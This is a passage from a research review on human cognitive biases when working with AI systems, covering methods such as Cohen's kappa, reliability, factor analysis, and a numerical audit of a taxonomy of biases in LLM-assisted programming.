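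These entries also need dates. GPT-3.5 did poorly on problems that people find easy, but the best model that Kelly and colleagues tested in 2026 got nearly all such questions right. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. If newer models' abilities are more even, that expectation will be less mistaken.

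### Judging one's own part

People who work with AI may also misjudge their own performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. They scored about 3 points above a baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points, according to the review *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026). The Dunning–Kruger effect, the usual pattern in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, became weaker or disappeared with AI.

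People overestimate their scores without AI too, so the 4-point gap alone does not show that AI caused the error. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment included a group without AI, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was wider when people had a chatbot. But in both experiments, people were judging answers they had produced with a machine, and they could overrate those answers while knowing that they would have done worse alone.

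*The LLM Fallacy* (Kim, Yu and Yi, 2026) describes a more specific mistake, in which people take output they produced with a large language model (LLM) as proof of their own independent competence. Someone who sends fluent Japanese emails with a chatbot's help might come to believe they can write Japanese. Kim and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias because it concerns people's view of their own competence, not their reliance on the output, and they note that it can occur even when the output is correct. They attribute it to several features of working with a chatbot. The user and the machine produce the text together, which makes it hard to tell who contributed what. The text reads like the work of a skilled person, the user does less of the thinking, and the process that generated the text is hidden.

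Kim and colleagues present an argument but no data. Their examples from programming, hiring and education are general patterns, and they call for controlled studies. They propose comparing how competent people think they are after working with and without the machine's help, and varying how visible the machine's contribution is.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites the closest evidence, a study in which students who practised with unrestricted access to an LLM did not recognise that their performance later declined in an unaided exam. But students can make this mistake without claiming the machine's work as their own. Suppose that students who practised alone expect 70 per cent in an exam and score 62, while those who practised with a chatbot also expect 70 but score 50. The chatbot group's overestimate is 12 points larger because its members did not notice that they had learned less,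 not because they rate themselves more highly. To show the LLM fallacy, researchers would need to find that assisted work raises people's estimates of what they can do alone. The question must specify "alone" because a person who always has a chatbot may reasonably count what they can do with it.

People can also misjudge how much a machine helps them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people on short tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5. They predicted their unaided times well, but tasks with AI took about twice as long as they expected. On the easier tasks, using AI was 10 seconds slower than working alone. Experience did not correct the error. In one study, people who had to use AI for the first two tasks chose it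 for 44.5 per cent of the later ones, compared with 27.7 per cent for people who had worked alone. The group that had to use AI was also more inclined to think it saved time.

Yu and colleagues also report that people use AI more than they expect to. One group said they would prefer to use it for 33 per cent of tasks, while another group, with a chatbot available, used it for 47 per cent. Because these were different people, the comparison cannot show which individuals misjudged themselves. Using the chatbot was also not necessarily a poor choice, since some people will happily spend ten seconds to avoid mental effort. When the researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, those with it reported less mental effort (1.74 compared with 2.36 on a seven-point scale).

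### Anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. *Position* (2024), a paper on claims about artificial general intelligence, describes it as ranging from using a human metaphor to attributing emotions and intelligence to a system. People know a lot about themselves and other people, so human behaviour is an obvious template for an unfamiliar machine.

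The template often gives correct predictions. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a meeting has moved to Tuesday. If the user thinks the chatbot now "believes" the meeting is on Tuesday, they will correctly predict that it will write "Tuesday" in the invitation. Anthis and colleagues note that humanlike behaviour can make a system easier to predict, because people can use what they know from dealing with each other. A catalogue should therefore count an attribution as an error only when it leads to a wrong prediction.

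People can make a reasoning error when they assume that a machine acquires knowledge as a person does. A person can usually remember whether they have read a particular book, so a user may ask Google's Gemini whether its training data included one. According to Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, the prevailing view is that a model cannot consult its training data, so Gemini has no more information about its own training data than about ChatGPT's.

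Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether humanlike presentation itself causes errors. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI system, and saw whether their choice had solved it. The AI system was right 66 per cent of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78 per cent of the time on easy problems and 23 per cent on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI system only for hard problems. The AI system had a name and appeared to type its answers for 59 participants, and was a plain "black box" for 58 others. At the end, 34 per cent of those who saw the humanlike version chose the AI system for both kinds of problem, compared with 15 per cent of those who saw the black box.

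Some of these choices were probably bad luck. A participant who tried each option on 15 easy problems would see the AI system do at least as well as people about 30 per cent of the time by chance. But chance does not readily explain the difference between the groups, so the humanlike presentation probably did mislead some people. Across ten problems of each kind, a participant who used the AI system for everything would solve 13.2 on average, only slightly fewer than the 14.4 solved under the best policy.

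Setting a standard is harder for beliefs about whether a machine has feelings. Reinecke discusses in a blog post Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Google denied it, but researchers have no agreed test for sentience. An entry can avoid this problem by covering only predictions that somebody can check, such as whether a chatbot will keep a promise to remind its user of something tomorrow.

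Saying "thank you" to a chatbot involves no such prediction. A broad category such as "humanization" could include both thanking a machine and believing it is sentient, but people may thank a chatbot out of habit or because they write all their messages the same way. Suppose 10 per cent of users believe a chatbot has feelings, and 60 per cent of them thank it, compared with 50 per cent of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a user who says "thank you" holds this belief is 6 ÷ (6 + 45), or about 12 per cent, only slightly higher than the 10 per cent for all users.

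## Checking that coders agree and categories hold together

Before relying on a taxonomy, a user needs to know whether different people apply its categories the same way, whether the test for each bias measures something stable, and whether the biases in each category belong together. Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing the others. Two coders might agree on every instance of a bias that has no stable test, and a bias with an excellent test might be grouped with unrelated biases. Someone building a taxonomy can meet all of Nickerson and colleagues' ending conditions without checking any of this.

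### Two coders and 200 actions

Suppose two people watch programmers working with a chatbot and separately judge whether each of 200 actions was biased:

| | Second coder: biased | Second coder: not biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: biased | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| First coder: not biased | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

They agree on 150 actions, so their observed agreement is 0.75. But they would sometimes agree even if their judgments were unrelated. The first coder calls half the actions biased and the second calls 45 per cent biased. By chance, they would both say "biased" for 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 of the actions and both say "not biased" for 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275, which makes 0.50 in total. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-coder agreement, corrects for this:

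κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

Kappa is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. These two coders achieved half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

The correction matters most for rare biases. Suppose the coders still disagree on 50 actions, split 30 and 20, but both say "biased" on only 10 and "not biased" on 140. Observed agreement is still 0.75, but chance agreement rises to 0.71 and kappa falls to 0.14. The coders agreed on only 10 of the 60 actions in which at least one of them saw bias. A team with many rare entries should therefore calculate kappa for each entry, because an overall figure may mostly reflect the common ones. It should also code enough cases to estimate kappa precisely. With 200 actions, a kappa of 0.50 has a 95 per cent confidence interval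 of roughly 0.38 to 0.62, but with 20 actions in the same proportions, the interval widens to about 0.12 to 0.88.

Coders can agree and still be wrong. If they were told to record automation bias whenever somebody accepts a machine's wrong answer, they would probably reach a high kappa, but they would be counting overreliance as automation bias.

Many teams discuss their disagreements until everyone is satisfied, as Dimara and colleagues did when they labelled tasks. Discussion is good for catching slips and vague definitions. But the two coders in the example could reach complete agreement by discussing their 50 disputed actions, whether their initial kappa was 0.50 or 0.14. One might defer to a more senior colleague, or they might settle hard cases with a rule they never write down. Negotiated agreement therefore does not show that outsiders could repeat the coding.

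Outsiders struggle most when categories overlap. *Relevance theory for mapping cognitive biases in fact-checking* sorts biases by whether they relate primarily to the effort of processing information or to its effect, but acknowledges that the two are not mutually exclusive. Colleagues can agree among themselves whether effort or effect is primary for anchoring, but newcomers need a rule. In a fair check, newcomers would code fresh cases alone, using only the written definitions, and the team would calculate kappa before anyone discussed the answers. If the team then rewrites a definition, it needs new cases to test the new wording.

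### Whether a test gives stable scores

A matched-pair experiment can show that a cue affects people on average. To find out whether some people are more prone to a bias than others, researchers need a reliable score for each person. One kind of reliability is internal consistency, meaning that people who show the bias on one item tend to show it on the others. Another is test–retest reliability, meaning that people get similar scores on different occasions. A reliability of 1 means scores contain no random error, and researchers commonly want at least 0.70.

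Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, equals *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) when all the items have the same variance, where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them. Four items with an average correlation of 0.2 give an alpha of 0.50, and twelve such items give 0.75. Researchers can't calculate alpha for a single item.

Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, tested 157 students at a French university for eight biases, then tried to improve five of the tests with new participants:

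| Bias | Reliability at first | Reliability after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Framing (choosing differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or losses) | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Overconfidence | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Hindsight bias | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Sunk cost fallacy (carrying on because of what one has already spent) | 0.35 | 0.08 |
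| Anchoring | 0.68 | Not revised |
| Base-rate neglect | 0.70 | Not revised |
| Belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) | −0.15 | Not revised |

The revisions show how much a test's results depend on its wording. In the first framing test, the gain and loss versions of each problem used the same story, so students may have recognised it and repeated their answer. The revised test had twice as many problems and used different stories with the same numbers. One pair described an out-of-control vehicle heading for a crowd and a train about to derail near a village, with 120 lives at stake in each. For overconfidence, Berthet replaced a general knowledge quiz with reasoning problems because the quiz scores were themselves unreliable.

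A test can show a large average effect and still be unreliable. The sunk cost test had one of the largest effects in the first study, 2.76 standard deviations, but a reliability of only 0.35. The effect is also less impressive than it sounds, because it measures how far the students' average rating was from 1 on a scale from 1 (the correct option) to 6 (the sunk cost option). Their average was 3.73, and a student who could not decide between the options would have scored 3.5.

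The standard for confirmation bias has a similar problem. In a later study, Berthet had students choose eight questions from a list of 20 to find out whether an interviewee had a certain trait. Eight of the 20 questions assumed that the interviewee had it, and these made up 51.7 per cent of the students' choices. The published effect of 3.64 standard deviations is measured from zero, but students choosing at random would pick these questions 40 per cent of the time on average. Measured from 40 per cent, the effect is about 0.8 standard deviations.

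Many researchers do not report reliability. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, reviewed 108 studies with 58,808 participants and found tests of individual differences for 41 biases. Of the 78 studies that used several items for a bias, only 14 reported how reliable the scores were. Most of the reported figures were above 0.70, though Berthet and de Gardelle warn that publication bias may have inflated them. Reported reliability for the sunk cost fallacy ranged from 0.03 to 0.76.

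Test–retest figures are scarcer still, and only two studies report any. One of them, *Individual differences in decision-making* (Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle, 2022), reports internal consistencies of 0.76 and 0.85 for framing, but a correlation of only 0.45 between people's scores on two occasions. People's answers were fairly consistent within a session, but less so between sessions. An employer who wanted to select staff by their resistance to framing would need scores that are stable over time.

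### Why weak correlations are hard to read

If two biases have a common cause that is stronger in some people than in others, those prone to one should tend to be prone to the other. In Berthet's first study, no correlation between any two of the eight biases exceeded 0.22, and only six of the 28 were statistically significant.

Unreliable tests can hide a real connection, because random error weakens correlations. The expected correlation between two sets of scores is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For framing and overconfidence, that multiplier was √(0.15 × 0.36), or about 0.23. The observed correlation of 0.17 could therefore reflect a true correlation of about 0.73.

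Berthet's second study, of 104 adults, makes such a strong connection unlikely. With the improved tests, the multiplier rose to √(0.74 × 0.81), or about 0.77, but the observed correlation fell to 0.06. Outcome bias was also essentially unrelated to the other two. The sample was too small to rule out weak connections, but a correlation of 0.73 should have been obvious.

Other researchers have found similar results with other tests. *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* reports that ten biases were mostly unrelated in 3,346 people, apart from two forms of overconfidence. In *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, people more susceptible to one bias were not similarly susceptible to another.

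These findings are evidence mainly against taxonomies that sort biases by their supposed cause. Kliegr and colleagues group biases by the feature of a rule that triggers them, and a programmer can use that grouping even if different readers make each error. Weak correlations also don't rule out a common cause that affects everyone equally, since correlations only reflect differences between people. Strong correlations wouldn't establish a shared bias either, because people who are bad at arithmetic or rush through a questionnaire might do poorly on several tests for that reason alone.

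### Three dimensions from 17 tasks

Researchers use factor analysis and related methods to find a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations between many tests. For instance, if people who score well on conjunction problems also tend to score well on base-rate and gambling problems, the three might belong to one dimension. The researcher still has to work out what that dimension is and name it.

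Ceschi, Costantini and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensions of decision-making*, started with 119 biases from six existing taxonomies. They analysed which biases these taxonomies tended to put together, chose 17 biases to represent the resulting groups, and tested 289 Italian students in two sessions of about an hour. They found three dimensions:

| Dimension | Biases in it |
|---|---|
| Mindware gaps (missing knowledge of probability or logic) | Conjunction fallacy, gambler's fallacy, base-rate fallacy, availability, representativeness and two others |
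| Valuation biases | Sunk cost fallacy, endowment effect, time discounting and extra cost effect at one end; optimism and the better-than-average effect at the other |
| Anchoring and adjustment | Anchoring, reference price, framing, and neglect of regression towards the mean |

If the grouping is right, it has consequences for taxonomies of the errors people make when reading machine output. Vakali and Tantalaki treat availability and representativeness as separate causes, but here they fall into one dimension. Anchoring and framing are grouped together here, as they are under "presentation" in Gulati and colleagues' taxonomy.

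The evidence for the grouping is limited. The three dimensions account for 32 per cent of the variation in scores on the 17 tasks, but three would account for at least 18 per cent (3/17) even if the tasks had nothing in common. Ceschi and colleagues then used a confirmatory analysis to check how well the grouping fit, but they ran it on the same 289 students, so a pattern that arose by chance would have appeared in both analyses. They also improved the fit by adding a link between framing and the valuation biases, where they had expected framing to belong. Testing the revised grouping on new people would be much more informative.

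The choice of items can also change the result. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, wrote two versions of a survey covering 13 biases and collected answers from 1,279 people. The two versions produced very different patterns of dimensions, although these should have matched if different problems for the same bias were interchangeable. According to Berthet, the reliability of the total score was 0.37 for one version and 0.23 for the other.

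Studies that test different sets of biases also disagree about the number of dimensions. Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle found that results from six established decision-making tasks could reasonably be combined into a single score, but that two dimensions fitted better once they added four more biases. Anyone building a catalogue would be unwise to treat any of these groupings as settled. Berthet and de Gardelle left their 41 biases unsorted, partly so that other researchers could use the tests to check existing taxonomies.

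### Nine tests of confirmation bias

A single entry can also cover several biases. People can favour a belief by looking for evidence that supports it, giving that evidence more weight, or remembering it better. If a researcher measures each process with a different task, any difference between the scores could come from the processes or the tasks.

The multitrait–multimethod design separates the effect of the trait from the effect of the method by measuring every trait with every method. Scores for one trait should agree across methods. If scores agree mainly because they come from the same method, the researcher has probably measured something about the task rather than the trait.

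Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle (2024) applied this design to 200 people in *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias*. They used three established tasks to measure each of three processes (searching for information, weighing evidence and recalling it), for a total of nine tests. In one task, people see cards showing E, C, 4 and 9 and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only E and 9 could prove the rule false, but people often choose 4. Another task involves a rule about numbers, and the third is the interview task with its list of questions. The researchers adapted the tasks to measure weighing by asking participants whether pieces of evidence were informative, and to measure recall by later asking which pieces they had seen before.

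Scores were more consistent within a process than within a task. Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle take this as evidence that the tests share a common factor "at least to some extent" and that they may capture a real confirmation bias.

Teovanović and Berthet, in *On a generality of confirmation bias*, seem to analyse the same data and published all 36 correlations, which average out as follows:

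| What two tests had in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The process but not the task | 0.30 |
| The task but not the process | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.16 |

The advantage for processes is small and comes from weighing evidence, where the average across tasks was 0.46. The average was 0.20 for information search and 0.25 for recall, no better than for tests that shared only a task. Participants also completed all the search tests first, then all the weighing tests, then all the recall tests, so a lapse of attention or a change of strategy partway through could have made scores for one process look more alike.

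A comparison of models supports the three processes more strongly than these averages do. A model with three related processes fitted the data significantly better than one with a single confirmation bias, while a model with three tasks did not. Adding a general factor to the three-process model did not significantly improve the fit. Teovanović and Berthet conclude that confirmation bias is a set of related but relatively independent biases. This fits the 2024 article if its common factor is something that different tasks share within each process, rather than one tendency behind all three.

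This is a good reason for a catalogue to record which process each entry covers. A reader who opens only the explanations that favour a loan applicant is searching selectively, while one who sees every explanation but dismisses the unfavourable ones is weighing them unequally. A screen that shows both kinds of explanation together might help the first reader but would not help the second.

### Whether many biases are one

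Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, propose that 17 biases are all forms of confirmation bias. In their view, each bias comes from one of six basic beliefs and people's habit of processing information in ways that fit what they already believe. The beliefs include "My experience is a reasonable reference", "I make correct assessments of the world" and "I am good".

Oeberst and Imhoff's account of a nervous speaker shows how this could work. The speaker treats their own experience as a guide to what the audience can see, so they start by asking how much of their nervousness shows. They notice that they are talking fast, overlook how still their hands are, and conclude that everybody can tell they are nervous. Oeberst and Imhoff explain the curse of knowledge and hindsight bias similarly, because people who know something use their own experience to judge those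 who don't.

The best evidence for the proposal comes from experiments in which one remedy, getting people to look for arguments against their current view, reduced confirmation bias, anchoring and hindsight bias. But biases with different causes can have the same remedy. For example, reading a patient's notes guards against both automation bias and complacency. Oeberst and Imhoff leave others to test a more demanding prediction, that biases based on the same belief should correlate more strongly than those based on different beliefs.

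Berthet's weak correlations do not settle whether the prediction is right, because only one of those eight biases, outcome bias, is among the 17. The prediction may also be hard to test if the basic beliefs are as widespread as Oeberst and Imhoff suppose. A belief that almost everyone holds equally strongly would produce little difference between people, and therefore weak correlations, even if it caused every bias on the list.

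Other psychologists explain some of the 17 biases by motivation, such as the wish to think well of oneself. Oeberst and Imhoff reply that motivation can strengthen these biases but is not needed to produce them. Another objection is that people with no prior belief can reach biased conclusions because the information they happen to encounter is unbalanced. Oeberst and Imhoff accept that some beliefs might begin this way, but doubt that people often start with no belief.

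A more serious problem is that the proposal defines belief so broadly that it is easy to find one to fit almost any bias. Oeberst and Imhoff count even a hypothesis that an experimenter has just given a participant. In automation bias, somebody who gives up a correct answer because a machine disagrees is hardly acting on the belief "I make correct assessments of the world". Oeberst and Imhoff could add a belief that machines are accurate, but if every bias that doesn't fit needs its own belief, the list is no shorter than before.

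Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, offer a rival unifying account, in which people adjust their beliefs and the evidence until the two form a coherent whole. *'Belief-Consistent Information Processing' vs. 'Coherence-Based Reasoning'* (2024), a paper for intelligence analysts, compares the two accounts and recommends Oeberst and Imhoff's as compulsory reading. In *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*, Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025) treat their process as a special case of Simon and Read's. It is likely to occur when a belief is strong enough to change how people see the evidence but changes little itself.

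Oeberst and colleagues also suggest that a belief created on the spot should bias people only if it does not conflict with one they already hold. An experiment by Hall and colleagues seems to contradict this. The experimenters secretly reversed participants' answers to political questions and showed them the results as their own, and the participants then justified the opposite of what they had said. Oeberst and colleagues acknowledge the conflict, but suggest that participants may have been trying to avoid looking careless.

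*Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* also looks for a common explanation, but divides biases into two opposite kinds. People with confirmation bias or anchoring give too much weight to their prior beliefs, while people who neglect base rates give them too little. If this is right, a catalogue that classed every bias as confirmation bias would give some readers the opposite of the advice they need. An inspector who trusts every flag from a fault detector, for example, needs to give more weight to what they knew before the flag appeared.

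### Biases towards AI output

None of these structural studies tested biases towards AI output, so their groupings cannot show whether automation bias belongs with authority bias, or whether either belongs with anchoring. The 41 biases in Berthet and de Gardelle's inventory include nothing specific to AI or automation. However, they may have missed tests of such biases, because they searched the literature in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and did not search for each bias by name.

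A multitrait–multimethod study could measure all three biases in the same people, using several tasks such as checking summaries, diagnosing patients and solving puzzles. The main obstacle is the number of items. Suppose a person's automation bias score is the share of wrong outputs they accept when the label names a machine, minus the share they accept when it names a human. Suppose also that people accept about half of the outputs under each label, and that their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With *n* wrong outputs under each label, the reliability of the score is about:

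0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.5/*n*)

Ten outputs under each label give a reliability of about 0.17, and reaching 0.70 takes about 117 per label. That is too many trial summaries to ask anyone to read, so the items would have to be short, like the emissions figures that Beck and colleagues used. Researchers could also collect more information from each item. Berthet reports that Bruine de Bruin and colleagues made their framing test more reliable by replacing a choice between two options with a six-point scale and adding more items. Similarly, asking readers how confident they are in each output, instead of only whether they accept it, might reduce the number of items needed.

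## Auditing a finished taxonomy

A reader can check much of a taxonomy using only the published paper and simple arithmetic. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, by Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, describes a fifteen-category taxonomy for programmers who use large language models (LLMs). It is a good one to try because the paper includes most of the counts and the taxonomy has entries for both automation bias and authority bias.

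### From 239 names to 15 categories

The taxonomy's counts add up. Its builders began with 239 names and removed eight duplicates, one bias with contradictory definitions and 77 biases they judged irrelevant to programming with an AI assistant, which left 153. They then reclassified 63 of these as heuristics, logical fallacies or cognitive effects, and sorted the remaining 90.

Removing the heuristics was sensible, but one researcher and a cognitive psychologist voted on what to keep, and the paper gives no rule for telling a bias from an effect. The 90 remaining items include the default effect, the contrast effect and the Google effect (forgetting what one can easily look up). Another pair of voters might well have kept a different set.

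According to the abstract, "cognitive psychologists" validated the categories. The method section mentions one, with eight years' experience, who took part in every stage. This psychologist checked the original pool, helped decide the exclusions, voted on the heuristics, and was one of three people who sorted the 90 biases separately before negotiating the final categories. The expertise is useful, but a check by someone who helped build the taxonomy isn't independent validation. The paper also doesn't report how often the three agreed before they negotiated.

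For each category, the table shows how many of the programmers' LLM-related actions the researchers assigned to it, and how many of those the programmers later undid, redid or discarded. An action could belong to several categories.

| Category | Tendency it covers | LLM-related actions | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant gratification | Taking a quick result despite later costs | 156 | 46 (29.5%) |
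| Suggester preference | Preferring a suggestion because its source is automated or more systematic | 102 | 22 (21.6%) |
| Familiarity preference | Keeping to familiar tools and methods | 89 | 25 (28.1%) |
| Memory bias | Using whatever is most recent or easiest to recall | 80 | 26 (32.5%) |
| Belief confirmation | Choosing or interpreting to fit prior beliefs | 77 | 26 (33.8%) |
| Fixation | Holding to an initial assumption despite new evidence | 76 | 33 (43.4%) |
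| Optimism/pessimism | Misjudging one's abilities, a tool or the likely outcome | 41 | 15 (36.6%) |
| Self-preference | Overvaluing one's own work or judgment | 31 | 12 (38.7%) |
| Humanization | Treating the tool as having human traits | 14 | 3 (21.4%) |
| Risk avoidance | Choosing certainty over a better expected result | 12 | 2 (16.7%) |
| Narrative preference | Attending to one perspective and ignoring others | Under 10 | Not given |
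| Generalization | Judging a group by one member, or the reverse | Under 10 | Not given |
| Comparison | Judging an option by what stands beside it | Under 10 | Not given |
| Resort to default | Keeping the default without looking further | 0 | None |
| Conspiracy | Seeing meaningful links that do not exist | 0 | None |

The builders grouped biases by how they influence decisions, but some categories contain opposite biases. Suggester preference includes automation bias and authority bias, but also reactive devaluation, which normally means thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Optimism/pessimism deliberately covers errors in both directions. A toolmaker who learned that errors in this category were common would not know whether to make users more confident or less.

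Other categories are hard to tell apart in practice. One developer copied ChatGPT's styling code into a web page although he was "not sure" it would work, and the paper uses this as its example of instant gratification. Another said he "did not want to deal with HTML", asked for a complete solution in Python and pasted it in without review. The paper uses this as an example of suggester preference, although his remark suggests that he wanted to avoid a chore, not that he thought ChatGPT had better judgment. Elsewhere, the paper uses the same developer's avoidance of HTML to illustrate belief confirmation and self-preference.

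### A percentage of what?

To see how often the biases occurred, the researchers watched seven students and seven professionals program for an hour each over Zoom. The participants worked on projects of their own, used whichever LLM they liked and thought aloud, then answered questions for 15 to 20 minutes. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as reading a file, running code or writing a prompt, and labelled 983 of them (48.8 per cent) as biased. The published totals give this table:

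| | Biased | Not biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action involved an LLM | 456 | 352 | 808 |
| Action did not involve an LLM | 527 | 678 | 1,205 |
| Total | 983 | 1,030 | 2,013 |

The abstract wrongly attributes 56.4 per cent of the biased actions to interactions with an LLM. That figure is the share of LLM-related actions that were biased (456 ÷ 808). Only 46.4 per cent of the biased actions involved an LLM (456 ÷ 983), so most did not. The results section reports this correctly, and recalculating its chi-square statistic (a measure of how far counts differ from those expected if two variables were unrelated) from the table gives the published value of 30.72.

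*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on managing AI-assisted programming, has already repeated the wrong version, and uses the biases to explain how AI can speed up programmers' output while making the resulting systems worse. A similar error occurred with the field study of ten developers at a startup. In *A Tale from the Trenches* (2020), Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues linked biases to about 70 per cent of *reversed* actions. In the abstract of a later magazine version, *Cognitive Biases in Software Development*, this became about 70 per cent of all observed actions. The correct figure for all observed actions, which appears in the results of both versions, is 45.7 per cent.

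With the right denominators, the researchers in the new study still saw bias in more of the LLM-related actions (56.4 per cent) than the others (43.7 per cent). They suggest that using an LLM makes biased actions more likely, but the programmers chose when to use one, and may have done so when a task was unfamiliar or dull. Some categories also apply mainly or only to LLM-related actions. For example, people may thank an LLM, but they don't thank a text editor. A fairer comparison would randomly assign similar tasks to be done with or without an LLM, and use only categories that could apply to both.

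The survey adds less than its place in the paper suggests. Twenty-two other developers read a scenario for each category and rated how often software developers experience it. According to the introduction, they chose "often" or "always" for 12 of the 15 categories, but the results section lists eight that passed 50 per cent. Two of those eight, resort to default and conspiracy, never occurred in the observed sessions. Suggester preference, the second most common category in LLM-related actions, was not among the eight. The respondents described their beliefs about developers in general, which are useful for training developers but can't confirm that the observers labelled anything correctly.

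### Whether the label predicts trouble

If a bias label picks out bad decisions, developers should regret a larger share of the labelled actions than of the unlabelled ones. The researchers used reversals to measure regret and found almost no difference. Developers reversed 29.8 per cent of the biased LLM-related actions and 29.5 per cent of all LLM-related actions.

That comparison is still slightly unfair because the second group contains the first, so the biased actions should be subtracted from it. Developers reversed about 136 of the 456 biased actions, which leaves 102 of the 352 unbiased ones, or 29.0 per cent. At that rate, they would have reversed about 132 of the biased actions, so the label accounts for roughly four extra reversals in 14 hours of programming.

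Individual categories might do better than an overall label, which averages categories with high and low reversal rates. Fixation looks the most promising. Developers reversed 33 of the 76 LLM-related actions with this label (43.4 per cent), compared with 205 of the other 732 (28.0 per cent). This was the highest rate of any category. Zhou and colleagues state in their introduction that fixation led to the largest number of reversals, but instant gratification led to more.

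The fixation result has a *p*-value of 0.0075, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time if fixation and reversal were unrelated. That is less impressive if the researchers tested every category they had observed. An occasional fluke is to be expected in 13 tests, and the Bonferroni correction they used elsewhere in the paper, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, would require a *p*-value below 0.0038. There may still be a real connection, but part of it comes from how fixation is defined, because an observer can usually tell that somebody is clinging to a wrong assumption only after it has turned out to be wrong. One participant ran into an error and copied the same block of code repeatedly before noticing that the file path was incorrect, so each copy was both a sign of fixation and something to discard.

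The paper's own counts do not support its other significant result, which concerns familiarity preference. The paper presents this result as an association with reversal among the 808 LLM-related actions, but gives the sample size as 505, which is the number of reversed actions in the whole study. A test of what predicts reversal must also include actions that were not reversed. The direction is also wrong, since developers reversed a slightly smaller share of the actions with this label (25 of 89, or 28.1 per cent) than of the others (213 of 719, or 29.6 per cent). Those counts give a chi-square of about 0.03, not the published 11.87. Perhaps the researchers tested whether reversed actions with this label were more likely to involve an LLM, which is a different question. Until they clarify this, the result should not count as evidence for the category.

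Suggester preference is the category most relevant to studying deference to machines, and its reversal rate of 21.6 per cent is below the average. The difference could be due to chance, or it could be because accepting the suggestions was mostly fine, or because the developers never found out which ones were bad.

### The older scheme

Zhou and colleagues built their taxonomy because they thought the existing one had failed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had sorted 28 biases into ten categories by their effect on developers' behaviour, including fixation, convenience, optimism and "subconscious action" (leaving the evaluation of information to a tool). The new team first applied those ten categories to its own recordings, with very different results:

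| | Startup study, ten categories | LLM study, same ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Actions labelled as biased | 953 of 2,084 (45.7%) | 949 of 2,013 (47.1%) |
| Biased actions later reversed | 79.6% | 27.1% |
| Other actions later reversed | 30.5% | 23.3% |

In the first study, the bias label strongly predicted reversal. In the second, the difference in reversal rates between biased and other actions was not statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues found this paradoxical because LLM-related actions were more likely than others both to be biased and to be reversed. They inferred that the old categories missed biases specific to working with LLMs.

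Bias and reversal can both be more common with LLM use and still be almost unrelated to each other. Developers reversed 29.5 per cent of LLM-related actions and 22.2 per cent of the rest. If bias had made no difference to those rates, they would have reversed 25.5 per cent of biased actions and 24.7 per cent of the others, because LLM-related actions made up a larger share of the biased ones. A study of this size could not have detected a gap of less than one percentage point. The missing association between bias and reversal was therefore no reason to expect undiscovered biases, though there may have been other reasons to look for them.

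The new taxonomy also increased the number of biased actions surprisingly little, from 949 to 983, even though it has more than three times as many biases as the old one. Some actions may have gained a label while others lost one, so the coding may have changed more than the net increase of 34 suggests. Still, a longer list should predict something that the shorter one misses, and the reversal rates for LLM-related actions give little sign that this one does.

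The old categories may have worked so well in the startup because the coders knew what happened next. Developers there reversed all 76 actions labelled as subconscious action, all 62 labelled as resort to default, and 72 of the 73 labelled as optimism. It would be odd if optimism about code were almost never justified. More likely, the coders noticed the optimism because the code failed, and overlooked similar moments when it worked.

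Doctors make the same mistake when they review each other's cases. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read the same eight case histories and pick out the biases from the same list. The physicians named an average of 3.45 biases when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis and 1.75 when it implied a right one. They also hardly agreed on which biases were present, with kappa between 0.000 and 0.044.

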